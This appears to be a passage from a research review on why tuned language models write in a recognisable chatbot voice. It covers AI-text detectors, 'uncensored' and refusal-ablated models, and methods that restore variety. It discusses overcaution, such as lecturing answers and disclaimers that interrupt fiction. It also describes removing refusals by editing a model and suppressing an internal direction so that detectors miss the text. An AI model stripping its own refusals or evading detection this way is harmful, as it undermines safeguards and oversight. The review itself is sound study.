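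Some of the clues have little to do with voice. The models had a title and a subtitle but no interview notes, so they had to make up experts and quotations. A good human writer in the same position might also have produced quotations that sound false. The experiment shows that experienced readers could recognise these articles, but not how well they would have done judging by the prose alone. All the models were also tuned and from 2024, so the results don't show what tuning contributed or how well people can recognise newer models.

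### Did raters ask for a less human voice?

Preference-tuning follows the choices of raters, so it matters whether raters want answers that sound human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested this with a score for human-like tone. The score compares how probable a text is, according to the early language model GPT-2, when different words come before it:

score = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) ]

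A score above zero means the text reads more like the words of a particular person than like those of an impersonal source. "Hello!" scores above zero, for example, and a piece of computer code scores below it. Four annotators labelled text samples as human-like or not, and those they labelled human-like had higher scores on average.

The researchers then applied the score to five large collections of answers in which people or models had marked the ones they preferred. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone. The difference was biggest in PRISM, which has many conversations about values and politics. Rejected answers there scored about 0.08 on average and preferred ones 0.04. The score is a logarithm, so this means the likelihood ratio was about 4 per cent lower for preferred answers. In the other four collections the difference was 1 or 2 per cent. For greetings, the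 preferred replies scored 3 per cent higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These differences in tone are small. We can't use the formula for the RLHF optimum to calculate how much training would amplify them, because it requires the share of raters who prefer each answer. But Cheng and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter chat model on 500 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, chosen at random rather than for their tone. After this training, the model's tone was less human-like.

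Models may therefore sound less human partly because raters preferred that. Someone who asks for the capital of Malawi may well prefer "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" to an answer that begins "Happy to help!" In a further study, researchers asked people to compare the original Llama 3 with a version they had trained to sound less human. Those who preferred the less human version said it gave more information in fewer words, or that they disliked software claiming to feel sorry. Others found the original friendlier and more engaging. People preferred the less human version for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

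Preferred answers may also score low for reasons other than raters' taste in tone. For example, when asked its age, one model answered that it was 30, while the preferred answer explained that it was an AI without a physical form. A rater could reject the first answer simply because it is false. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appeared in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so anyone choosing the correct answers would also have chosen the impersonal ones.

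The score also measures something narrower than resemblance to human writing. An encyclopaedia article sounds impersonal even if a person wrote it, and "Happy to help!" raises the score although many people associate it with chatbots. High-scoring texts contain many pronouns and auxiliary verbs, while low-scoring ones contain long words and analytical language. Biber's contrast between involved and informational language is much the same. A preference for low scores could help explain why tuned models write in an informational style, but it doesn't explain their particular words or punctuation.

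By this measure, tuning might make text sound more human in some respects. Chatbots' answers scored about 1 per cent higher than ordinary web text, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the human-like tone comes from tuning. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a reply to a question is naturally more personal than the average web page. When people and ChatGPT answered the same questions, the people's answers scored about 4 per cent higher.

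### What detectors flag

Some AI-text detectors use a language model's probabilities to judge whether a text has the statistical patterns of machine writing, while others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text (*Style as a Confound*, 2026). Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, are classifiers. On the articles that Russell and colleagues collected, Pangram caught 98 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent.

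Detection software rates text from base models as much more likely to be human than text from tuned models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B continue texts from their first sentence. When a person had written that sentence, Pangram gave the base model's continuations an average probability of 98.8 per cent of being human, and the tuned model's 17.1 per cent. GPTZero's figures were 96.7 and 30.3 per cent. The gap was similar for Qwen3 8B and for openings written by AI.

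Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base and tuned versions of several models continue the openings of 500 human texts in five genres, nearly all from before ChatGPT. They kept only continuations within 20 per cent of the human original's length, and removed base-model outputs that had broken down into repetition or nonsense.

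Their first measure was how much of each continuation already existed elsewhere, word for word. They searched a collection of about 600 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 2023. For every word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in the collection. In a text containing "at the end of the day", for instance, "at" would start a run of at least six words. The table gives the average length of these runs.

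| Genre | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

People score highest in every genre, followed by base models and then tuned models. But the human scores are partly inflated, because the collection includes some of the sources that the human texts came from, such as the website that supplied the essays, so a student's essay could match a copy of itself. Base models may also have memorised some of these texts in pretraining and recited them. Overlap is also not the same as human-likeness, since a plagiarist would score very high and an original writer low. Still, the drop from base to tuned models shows that tuned models reuse fewer of the word sequences people have already written.

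The difference was much bigger with the detectors. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5 per cent and 2.9 per cent. The other detectors also flagged the tuned models more often, except for Fast-DetectGPT, which was also more likely to flag human text by mistake.

Differences in the prompts account for part of the gap in detection rates. The base models continued a text, while the tuned models received a chat-format request to write, say, a news article with a given opening. With these different prompts, the overall gap was 89 points. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw text, tuning still raised the detection rate by 90 points for Gemma 2, 51 for Llama 3.1 and 31 for Qwen 2.5. The prompt therefore seems to matter little for Gemma and a great deal for Qwen. The chat template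 similarly affected the variety of answers in the experiments by Yun and colleagues.

### Why a low score does not mean human-like

Even with identical prompts, detectors may miss base-model text because they haven't learned to recognise it. A classifier learns whatever separates its human examples from its machine examples. If most of the machine examples came from chat models, it will learn the chatbot style and probably learn little about the quirks of base models. Detectors' training data likely does lean towards chat models, since schools and publishers mainly want to catch text from ChatGPT and similar products, but neither study documents the training data for Pangram or GPTZero.

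Reinhart and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their more flexible classifier did recognise base models' text, so software can detect such text if it has suitable examples. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that current detectors respond more to artefacts of tuning and to the surrounding text than to any general property of machine writing.

Detectors can make many errors on text unlike their training examples. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one publicly available detector trained on English flagged 81.4 per cent of Kazakh passages written by people. It also tended to rate human passages as more machine-like than machine-written ones. After training on Kazakh examples, other detectors almost always rated the machine-written passages as more machine-like. A high detector score therefore does not always mean that text is unlike human writing. *Style as a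 Confound* examines similar false alarms for academic English by non-native writers.

For English prose by known models, high scores are more informative than low ones. Pangram flagged between 96 and 100 per cent of the text from each of 11 tuned models, from six families, and rarely flagged human writing, so tuned models' text clearly has features that set it apart. These features may differ between models, because a classifier can learn several distinct styles and label them all "AI". High detection rates for many models are therefore weak evidence that the models share one voice, and they don't measure how varied the text is.

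The text that detectors classify as human also differs from what readers would call good writing. When Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the continuations in pairs, it preferred the tuned models to the base models 94 per cent of the time for fluency and 97 per cent for relevance. Claude is a tuned model and may favour prose like its own, but one of the researchers, who rated 60 pairs without knowing which model had written what, also gave the tuned models higher marks. Neither Anand's team nor Xu's asked readers which continuations seemed human. The Turing tests and the experiment with articles did ask readers, but the only machines tested were tuned models and ELIZA. None of these experiments tested whether people, and not just detectors, find base-model prose more human.

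### Suppressing one direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the chatbot style inside the models. A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A consistent difference between two groups of points is a direction in that space. The researchers compared these lists in the base and tuned versions of a model as both wrote, and took the average difference as the direction in which tuning had moved the model. Earlier researchers had used the same idea to find a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests.

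They then suppressed this direction in the tuned model as it wrote, without retraining it. If the direction carries the chatbot style, suppressing it should make the model's text less recognisable.

In seven of the 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. For example, the rate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. The rate fell by 36 points for Mistral 7B and by 10 for the smallest Qwen model. Suppressing random directions in four of the models never lowered the rate by more than 1.6 points, so disturbing the model arbitrarily doesn't explain the effect. Detectors that weren't used to design the method usually showed a smaller drop.

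This is good evidence that tuning changes something inside these models that makes their text recognisable. But the lower scores don't show that the altered models write like people, because the detector can also give lower scores to kinds of text it hasn't learned to recognise. The altered models often wrote more directly, with fewer headings and rhetorical flourishes, but sometimes lost detail or became less coherent. On a five-point scale, Claude rated their text about three-quarters of a point below the unaltered models' for both fluency and relevance. The direction therefore accounts for some of the useful effects of tuning as well as its style.

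The method hardly worked on Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, where Pangram's detection rate fell by only 6 points. The rate fell by 73 points for Meta's chat model, which started from the same Llama 3.1 base model as Tülu 3, so the difference between those two must come from how their developers tuned them.

Anand and colleagues repeated the test after each stage of training. The table shows how many percentage points Pangram's detection rate changed when they suppressed the direction, averaged over the five genres.

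| Stage | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −43 | +5 |
| After DPO | −3 | −5 |
| After reinforcement learning | −6 | −6 |

The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces the most stable part of the recognisable style. In Tülu 3, suppression worked far better after supervised fine-tuning than later, but the finished model still had the style, and Pangram flagged 99 per cent of its unaltered text. DPO may have spread the style over many directions, or added features that this method can't remove. In OLMo 3, suppression had little effect at any stage. The table therefore shows how much of the style a single direction carries at each stage, not how much of it that stage created. To measure that, we would compare how often Pangram flags the unaltered model's text before and after each stage.

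## Whether uncensored models write more like people

Some users who dislike the chatbot voice recommend "uncensored" models to avoid it. The label covers several kinds of model, which have had different amounts of the usual tuning. In the main direct comparison with human writing, uncensored models wrote tweets slightly more like people's than ordinary chat models did. The lack of refusals may not explain this difference, because the two groups also differed in most of their other training.

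### Four kinds of model with one name

Some people call base models uncensored because they have had no tuning and will continue almost any text, including text that a chatbot would decline to write. In the studies of prose and detection software, base models wrote more like people than tuned models did in most respects, at least in English. The popular claim is therefore largely right if "uncensored" means a base model, but base models often don't do what a user asks.

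Developers make a refusal-filtered fine-tune by deleting the refusals from a set of example answers, then training a model on the rest to act as an assistant. Dolphin and Hermes are two well-known series. If the developer starts from a base model, the result has neither the original company's preference-tuning nor its refusals. We should expect such a model to write like whoever wrote its examples.

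A refusal-ablated model is a chat model edited after training to stop refusing requests. It keeps the rest of its supervised fine-tuning and preference-tuning, so its style should stay much the same unless the edit has side effects.

Finally, a company can give its own chat model permissive rules, as xAI has done with Grok. Such a model still goes through ordinary tuning, but with a shorter list of things to refuse, and that is no reason to expect more human prose. Grok's imitations of Amazon reviewers formed one of the two tightest clusters in Gupta and Ishihara's test, though this was weak evidence that they lacked variety.

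Models also differ in how permissive they are. For *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 166 prompts of kinds that leading chatbots usually refuse. A model earned credit for answering, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where it earned credit for refusing. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57 out of 100 when it reasoned before answering and 43 when it didn't, so even it refused many of the requests. Grok 4 scored 51, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15 and GPT-5 scored 11.

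### Whose answers Dolphin and Hermes learned from

The original Dolphin dataset copied the approach of Microsoft's Orca project, which trained a smaller model on answers from larger ones. Hartford explains in the announcement, *Dolphin*, that the questions came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. GPT-4 wrote about 1 million of the answers and GPT-3.5 about 3.5 million. Hartford and other volunteers then filtered out refusals, evasive answers and what they regarded as bias or "alignment".

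An early Hermes model was trained on similar material. According to teknium, in *OpenHermes-7B*, the training data contained 242,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-4. Filtering removed OpenAI's refusals and disclaimers, along with examples containing phrases such as "As an AI".

These filters remove particular kinds of content but don't change the style of what remains. They would delete an answer that begins by explaining that an AI can't give medical advice, but keep one that responds to a question about bad sleep with a title, two bulleted lists and a closing rule of thumb. A model fine-tuned on the remaining answers is likely to pick up the habits of OpenAI's models, much as GPT-5.5 picked up its goblins from earlier models' answers. It might still write more varied text than ChatGPT, because it skipped a round of preference-tuning that could have narrowed its output further.

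Later Hermes models learned from more varied examples. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions role-play, creative writing and reasoning tasks, and describes training the model to follow instructions exactly and "neutrally". Hermes 4 was trained on about 5 million examples, most of them newly written by other models. To make one, a program took a passage from the web and had a model turn it into another kind of text, such as a rap song. Models then wrote a task inspired by the result and answered it.

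Another language model graded each answer, usually on style and tone as well as relevance and coherence. If an answer failed, the program tried again until one passed or it ran out of attempts. This is close to rejection sampling, which Lambert counts as preference-tuning. Hermes 4 can therefore refuse few requests and still write in the style that the grading model scored well.

Filtering may not remove all the lecturing. In an online discussion titled *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that a supposedly uncensored model had answered a question about an illegal drug with warnings and advice to seek help. The user blamed the fine-tuning data, saying the Mistral base model did not respond this way. A reply, apparently from Hartford, said that "uncensored" means only that the fine-tuning examples contain no refusals, and that the base model still has its own biases. The exchange doesn't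 settle whether the warnings came from the fine-tuning data or the base model.

### Nine models rewrite tweets

Tuck and Verma (2024), in *Unmasking the Imposters*, compared four models they call "censored" with five uncensored ones. The censored models were GPT-4o and the developers' own 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. The uncensored models were Dolphin versions of the same three open models and Hermes versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. All five uncensored models were fine-tunes, so we can't extend the results to base models or refusal-ablated ones.

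The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 91,000 tweets. GPT-4o was probably not fine-tuned, because the procedure they describe requires access to a model's parameters, which OpenAI keeps private. They then gave each model about 5,000 human tweets, each labelled with an emotion, and asked it to rewrite them, keeping the emotion but changing the words and sentence structure.

Before the comparison, a program deleted tweets with chatbot phrases such as "I cannot create explicit content", so the remaining differences concern how the models write when they do answer. It also deleted very short tweets, duplicates and tweets that were mostly symbols. In total, it removed 12 per cent of the tweets by Qwen2's official version, at most 5 per cent of any other model's and 3 per cent of the human ones. The program also spelled out contractions and turned emojis into words, which may have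 hidden some differences between people and chatbots.

The table gives each group's average. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual tweets. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

| Measure | People | Censored | Uncensored | d, people and censored | d, people and uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the words within a tweet | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.265 | 0.051 |
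| Entropy of word pairs | 3.49 | 3.39 | 3.44 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Different words per tweet | 15.65 | 15.35 | 15.62 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Share of word pairs that are different | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The uncensored models were closer to people on the first three measures. The largest gap was in how similar the words within a tweet were in meaning. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human tweet would score higher on this measure than one from a censored model about 57 per cent of the time, and higher than one from an uncensored model about 51 per cent of the time, and most readers wouldn't notice either difference.

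It is also unclear what this measure captures. Tuck and Verma note that a high score can mean a text is coherent or repetitive. The formula they print can't give scores near 0.86 for tweets of ordinary length, so they probably calculated the scores some other way.

The human tweets probably had higher entropy because they were a few per cent longer. When no word pair occurs twice in a tweet, entropy depends only on the number of pairs. Eight different pairs give 3 bits, and sixteen give 4. Nearly 99 per cent of the pairs in these tweets were different, so the measure mostly reflects length. The last row of the table measures repetition, and the three groups did not differ significantly on it.

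The p-values make these differences look more certain than they are. Some are below 10^-50, but they were calculated as if about 44,000 tweets were independent, when the machine-written ones come from only nine models and are all rewrites of the same originals. The censored models also differed a great deal from one another. GPT-4o's tweets had higher entropy than people's, those from Mistral's official version were close to the human average, and Qwen2's were lower. None of the measures compared one tweet with another, so they can't show whether a model keeps writing much the same tweet.

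### Detection and toxicity

Detectors showed a bigger difference. Tuck and Verma trained new detectors for each of the nine models, using that model's tweets and the human originals, because commercial detectors may miss text from a model they were not trained on. The table shows how often one of their two strongest detectors was right. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Family | Developer's own version | Dolphin | Hermes |
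|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 92.4% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Mistral | 94.5% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2 | 95.4% | 86.5% | not tested |

With this detector, every uncensored version was harder to recognise than the official version from the same family. The Mistral version of Hermes lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the Llama 3 version lowered it by only 1.6 points, or about 14 of the 886 test tweets. With two of the six detectors, the Llama 3 version was slightly easier to recognise than Meta's own model. Both Hermes models belong to the uncensored group, so a lack of refusals cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell so much more for one than for the other.

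The detector was right between 76 and 91 per cent of the time, so Tuck and Verma exaggerate when they describe the uncensored models' text as nearly indistinguishable from human writing. A model could also fool a detector by copying more of the human original, but that probably isn't the main explanation, because the two groups' rewrites were about equally similar to the originals on average.

The human tweets were more toxic than most of the censored models' rewrites, and some uncensored models came close to the human level. Toning down an angry tweet makes it less like the original, so this could be one way refusal training affects style. But Llama 3's official version did not reliably avoid toxic language, and its uncensored versions and the Dolphin version of Qwen2 were comparatively mild. That Dolphin model was still the second hardest to detect, so a model doesn't need to be toxic to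 be hard to detect.

The two groups differ in many ways besides refusals. Meta used preference-tuning for its chat version of Llama 3, whereas Hartford planned to build Dolphin on base models. If the Dolphin models in this test followed that plan, they lacked the original developers' preference-tuning, which might explain the results as well as the difference in refusals does. The example answers used to train the Dolphin models also came from other sources.

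The fine-tuning on tweets makes the comparison even harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary web text, the models regained much of the human-likeness, as measured by detectors, that they had lost in earlier tuning. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on real social media posts write more like the people who posted them than models given only instructions do. Fine-tuning on the 91,000 tweets may therefore have removed much of the official versions' chatbot style before the test, and the difference between the groups might have been larger without it.

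All the open models in the test are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The task also left little room for a distinctive style, because the original tweet already supplied the subject and the emotion. The results may not apply to a long answer or a short story by a current model.

### The same model with and without refusals

Refusal-ablated models allow a much cleaner test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after the edit. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, made this comparison with one model from Google and one from Alibaba, on a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" against its own decision.

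The four versions made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five attempts at each decision. The original models never refused, so Fafuła treats any change after the edit as a side effect.

| Measure | Google's model | Alibaba's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Length of the confession | up 4.0 words | up 7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.68 before, 2.73 after | 3.46 before, 1.29 after |
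| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 before, 2.18 after | 1.29 before, 2.28 after |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

The increase in optimism is the most reliable result, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. It appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. The counts of words expressing doubt or concession are more exploratory, because Fafuła settled on the word lists only after the run.

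Longer confessions could lower the rate of uncertainty words by diluting them. In Alibaba's model, dilution would explain the whole drop in that rate only if the original confessions averaged about four words. It cannot explain the rise in concessions, so the wording itself changed.

Fafuła's study doesn't show whether the writing became more human, because it had no confessions by human fund managers for comparison. The texts used fewer words of doubt, which users tired of hedging might welcome, but they also had longer sentences and more uses of "although" and "despite", which doesn't obviously sound more like a person. Fafuła also didn't run the texts through detectors, whereas Anand and colleagues did so after suppressing the chatbot style inside several models.

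The edit did not make the bets more varied. All five attempts at a decision agreed in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, both before and after it. Alibaba's model did vary its time horizon more after the edit, choosing one week for about 55 per cent of its decisions, down from about 95 per cent. Google's model chose one week almost every time in both versions.

Fafuła rejects the explanation that the edited models were simply freer to express what they "thought" all along. One reason is that there were no refusals to remove. Another is that this explanation predicts more confidence in both models, but confidence fell slightly in one of them. The second reason is stronger, because safety training can also teach a model to sound careful when it does answer, and an edit aimed at refusals might affect that too.

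Fafuła's technical problems also matter for anyone who tries such models at home. In a pilot, the original and edited versions used different compression, and the main finding changed when Fafuła repeated the test with uncompressed copies. In a later run, an outdated chat template garbled the instructions for the edited Google model, so Fafuła discarded the results and started again. If an edited model sounds different to a user, the cause may be its template or compression rather than the editing.

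The results show that removing refusals can change how a model writes about a harmless topic. They come from a single task in Polish, and the same developer removed the refusals from both models, so the change might be different with another task, language or way of removing refusals.

### Are refusals part of the unnatural voice?

Many users would say that these tests leave out what sounds most inhuman, the refusals and lectures. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* quotes Hartford's demand that a model simply answer, without "arguing with me". Hartford is mainly concerned with control, since he thinks different political and religious groups should each have a model that suits them. But he is also describing a tone that many people would find odd in a friend or colleague.

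Research on refusals supports part of this complaint. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as expressing moral judgements, in styles ranging from a brief, unexplained no to criticism of the request. In the user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to answers that complied in part.

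People can dislike a refusal without finding it inhuman, since people refuse requests too. A pharmacist who won't sell somebody a drug may be just as annoying as a chatbot. A chatbot sounds unnatural when it refuses by lecturing someone who asked an innocent question, or by using the same apologetic sentences every time.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives an example of a model that answers a question but still lectures. Somebody asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model replies that the question "requires a careful response", lists numbered tactics and then warns that such moves might violate safety policies on violence. A language model acting as judge classed this as a normal answer, so it would not count towards a refusal rate. People complain about replies like this, but a filter or edit aimed only at refusals might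 leave them untouched.

Models can also tone down what people write without refusing anything. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* tested this by asking models to polish human messages.

 

In that 2026 study, Llama 3.1 8B removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it, exclamation marks from 71 per cent and drawn-out spellings such as "sooo" from 55 per cent. It refused to rewrite only 7.5 per cent of the messages in a collection chosen for toxicity, and nearly all of those it refused were very hostile or explicit. Removing its refusals would bring back those few messages, but probably wouldn't restore the swearing and exclamation marks it deleted from the rest.

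Some of this tidying is to be expected when a model is asked to "polish" a message. But Qwen3 14B removed profanity from only 26 per cent of the messages and exclamation marks from only 8 per cent, and the Qwen models almost never refused. The amount of tidying therefore depends a good deal on the model, though two models are too few to show that models that refuse more also tidy more.

The users' argument is strongest for dark or hostile subjects, where a chatbot's caution is obvious. But chatbots rarely refuse to write a cover letter or a bedtime story, so a model without refusals could easily write a cover letter just as full of "crucial" and "furthermore".

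### Fiction, villains and forum posts

Fiction would be a good test, since writers often need to depict cruelty and deceit as well as write in a distinctive voice. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an uncensored model's stories with those of the model it came from, for variety or for resemblance to human fiction. The nearest evidence is in Teknium and colleagues' report on Hermes 4, whose 14-billion-parameter version has the same base model as Alibaba's Qwen3 14B but was tuned differently. The table shows both models' scores for permissiveness and on a creative-writing benchmark graded by a language model. Scores in brackets are for answers the models gave without reasoning first.

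| Model | Permissiveness | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 (39.9) | 61.6 (35.5) |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 (23.4) | 66.6 (51.6) |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 (43.2) | 79.3 (50.6) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 80.3 |

Hermes 4 14B was much more permissive than Qwen3 14B but scored lower for creative writing, both with and without reasoning. The largest Hermes 4 model scored about the same as DeepSeek R1, which refused far more. Greater permissiveness therefore didn't guarantee a higher score from the judge. But the judge rated quality, not how human the writing sounded, and might have scored polished chatbot prose above more human writing.

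Teknium and colleagues also write that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted fictional scenes with reminders that they were AI, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. They thought Hermes 4 imitated a given author's rhythm and word choice better than other open models did. These are developers' impressions of their own product, without blind readers or counts, but they fit the complaint that disclaimers spoil fiction.

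Hermes 4 also wrote differently when its developers replaced the word "assistant" with "me" in the chat template and gave it suitable instructions. It often wrote in the first person, as an equal, with fewer disclaimers. Yun and colleagues found that the template can bring out a model's assistant style, and Hermes 4 evidently has such a style despite its permissive training.

Villains are a harder test of whether safety training limits fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored the performances, deducting points whenever they did not fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

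The researchers blame safety training for poor villain role-play, and point out that Claude models played villains worse than their general reputation would suggest. But Grok 4, which was far more permissive in the Hermes test, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 as a villain (2.54 and 2.48). GLM-4.6 scored highest, at 2.96. Willingness to answer risky requests therefore doesn't seem to be enough to play a villain well.

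The models' mistakes also don't look like refusals. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats but no cunning, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceit more than open aggression. That is possible, but they tested no base or uncensored models.

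Their analysis of character traits gives only weak support to that explanation. Across all the characters, negative traits had the largest average penalty, at 3.41 compared with 3.16 for positive ones. But among the villains, the penalty was 3.74 for "loyal", 3.39 for "manipulative" and 3.33 for "cruel". Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so that figure is uncertain, but if models mainly struggled with traits that safety training discourages, we would expect "loyal" to have the smallest penalty of the three. Villains may be hard to play for reasons unrelated to safety training.

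Researchers who simulate social networks have a reason to use uncensored models, because real users insult each other. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) required, among other things, that its model be uncensored. However, a model that can write insults may not use them where people would.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used an uncensored Dolphin model to simulate the users of a technology forum. The researchers ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 periods of the same length on Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. The simulated users discussed nearly the same topics as the real ones, but their messages were more toxic on average. Real users were more polite when they started a thread and ruder when they replied.

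## Methods that bring back variety or a human voice

Some methods aim directly at variety or a human voice, while removing refusals is at best an indirect way to change how a model writes. The results of these direct methods are also evidence about what causes the loss of variety or voice. If a new prompt makes a tuned model's answers varied again, tuning cannot have erased that variety. If changing one part of training prevents the loss, that part was at least partly responsible.

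### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest remedy is verbalized sampling, from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a single joke, but should be a spread of jokes similar to what the model learned in pretraining when the user asks for a set with probabilities.

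Given an ordinary request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" three separate times, a model wrote each time about a woman called Elara who had vanished from the bed she shared with Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per method for each of 100 poems, stories and jokes. Answers from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as answers to ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average scores.

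| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for five jokes. Asking the model to give probabilities as well seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. In 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities when asked only for many answers, and 87 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 per cent without probabilities and 94 per cent with them.

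Asking for five answers at once, with or without their probabilities, lowered the quality of the answers, but less so in larger models. Two other versions, one where the model reasons first and another where it gives its answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the poem test on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45 per cent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 21 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 11 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout, so a different prompt could still recover the variety that seemed to disappear during DPO. Verbalized sampling did not reverse the drop from 45 to about 30 per cent that came with supervised fine-tuning, although some of the base model's extra variety may have been undesirable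 text.

Part of the gain may come simply from the model being able to avoid repeating earlier jokes when it writes five in one reply, which it can't do across separate requests. West and Potts found that tuned models spread random numbers more evenly in a list, partly by avoiding repeats. The list is just as useful to somebody who wants five different jokes, but it is weaker evidence that the prompt has recovered the base model's own distribution.

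Springer and colleagues also asked tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to write several stories at once and make them diverse. In features such as character names, places and genres, these stories varied more than stories requested separately, but less than the base models' stories. Tuned models evidently retain some variety that separate requests don't bring out, but the prompts researchers have tried don't recover all the variety of the base models.

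### Letting the base model choose some of the words

If the base model still has the variety, it can write part of the answer. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the base and tuned versions of a model write each answer together, with a simple rule to decide which one supplies the next token. In the best version of the rule, the tuned model handles punctuation and layout. Elsewhere, the base model takes over whenever its most likely next token has a probability below a set threshold, a sign that many continuations are plausible. If a user asks for a summer destination in the United States, for example, the base model might choose the place and the tuned model might write most of the sentence around it. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the answer.

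When given the same prompt ten times, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced 8.1 distinct answers on average, with a quality score of 1.3 from a reward model. The tuned version produced 2.6 distinct answers and scored 7.6. On a combined measure of diversity and quality, a mixture of the two did 21.3 per cent better than the strongest other method that needs no retraining.

Four expert raters found the mixture's answers more diverse than the tuned model's for 79 per cent of prompts in one collection and 64 per cent in another. They also rated the mixture's answers higher for quality, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 in the first collection. This is surprising, since the tuned model is supposed to supply the mixture's quality. The tuned model's answers had an automatic quality score of only 5.9 in this comparison. They may have been generated at a higher temperature than people normally use, though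 different prompts could also explain the lower score.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second tuned model and kept the same rule, and the gain almost vanished. The variety therefore came from the base model, not from combining two models. Switching between the base and tuned models at random mainly varied the wording and had less effect on the meaning. Tuning must have removed options at points where the base model had many, but we can't tell from the experiment which stage removed them, because the tuned model had gone through all of them.

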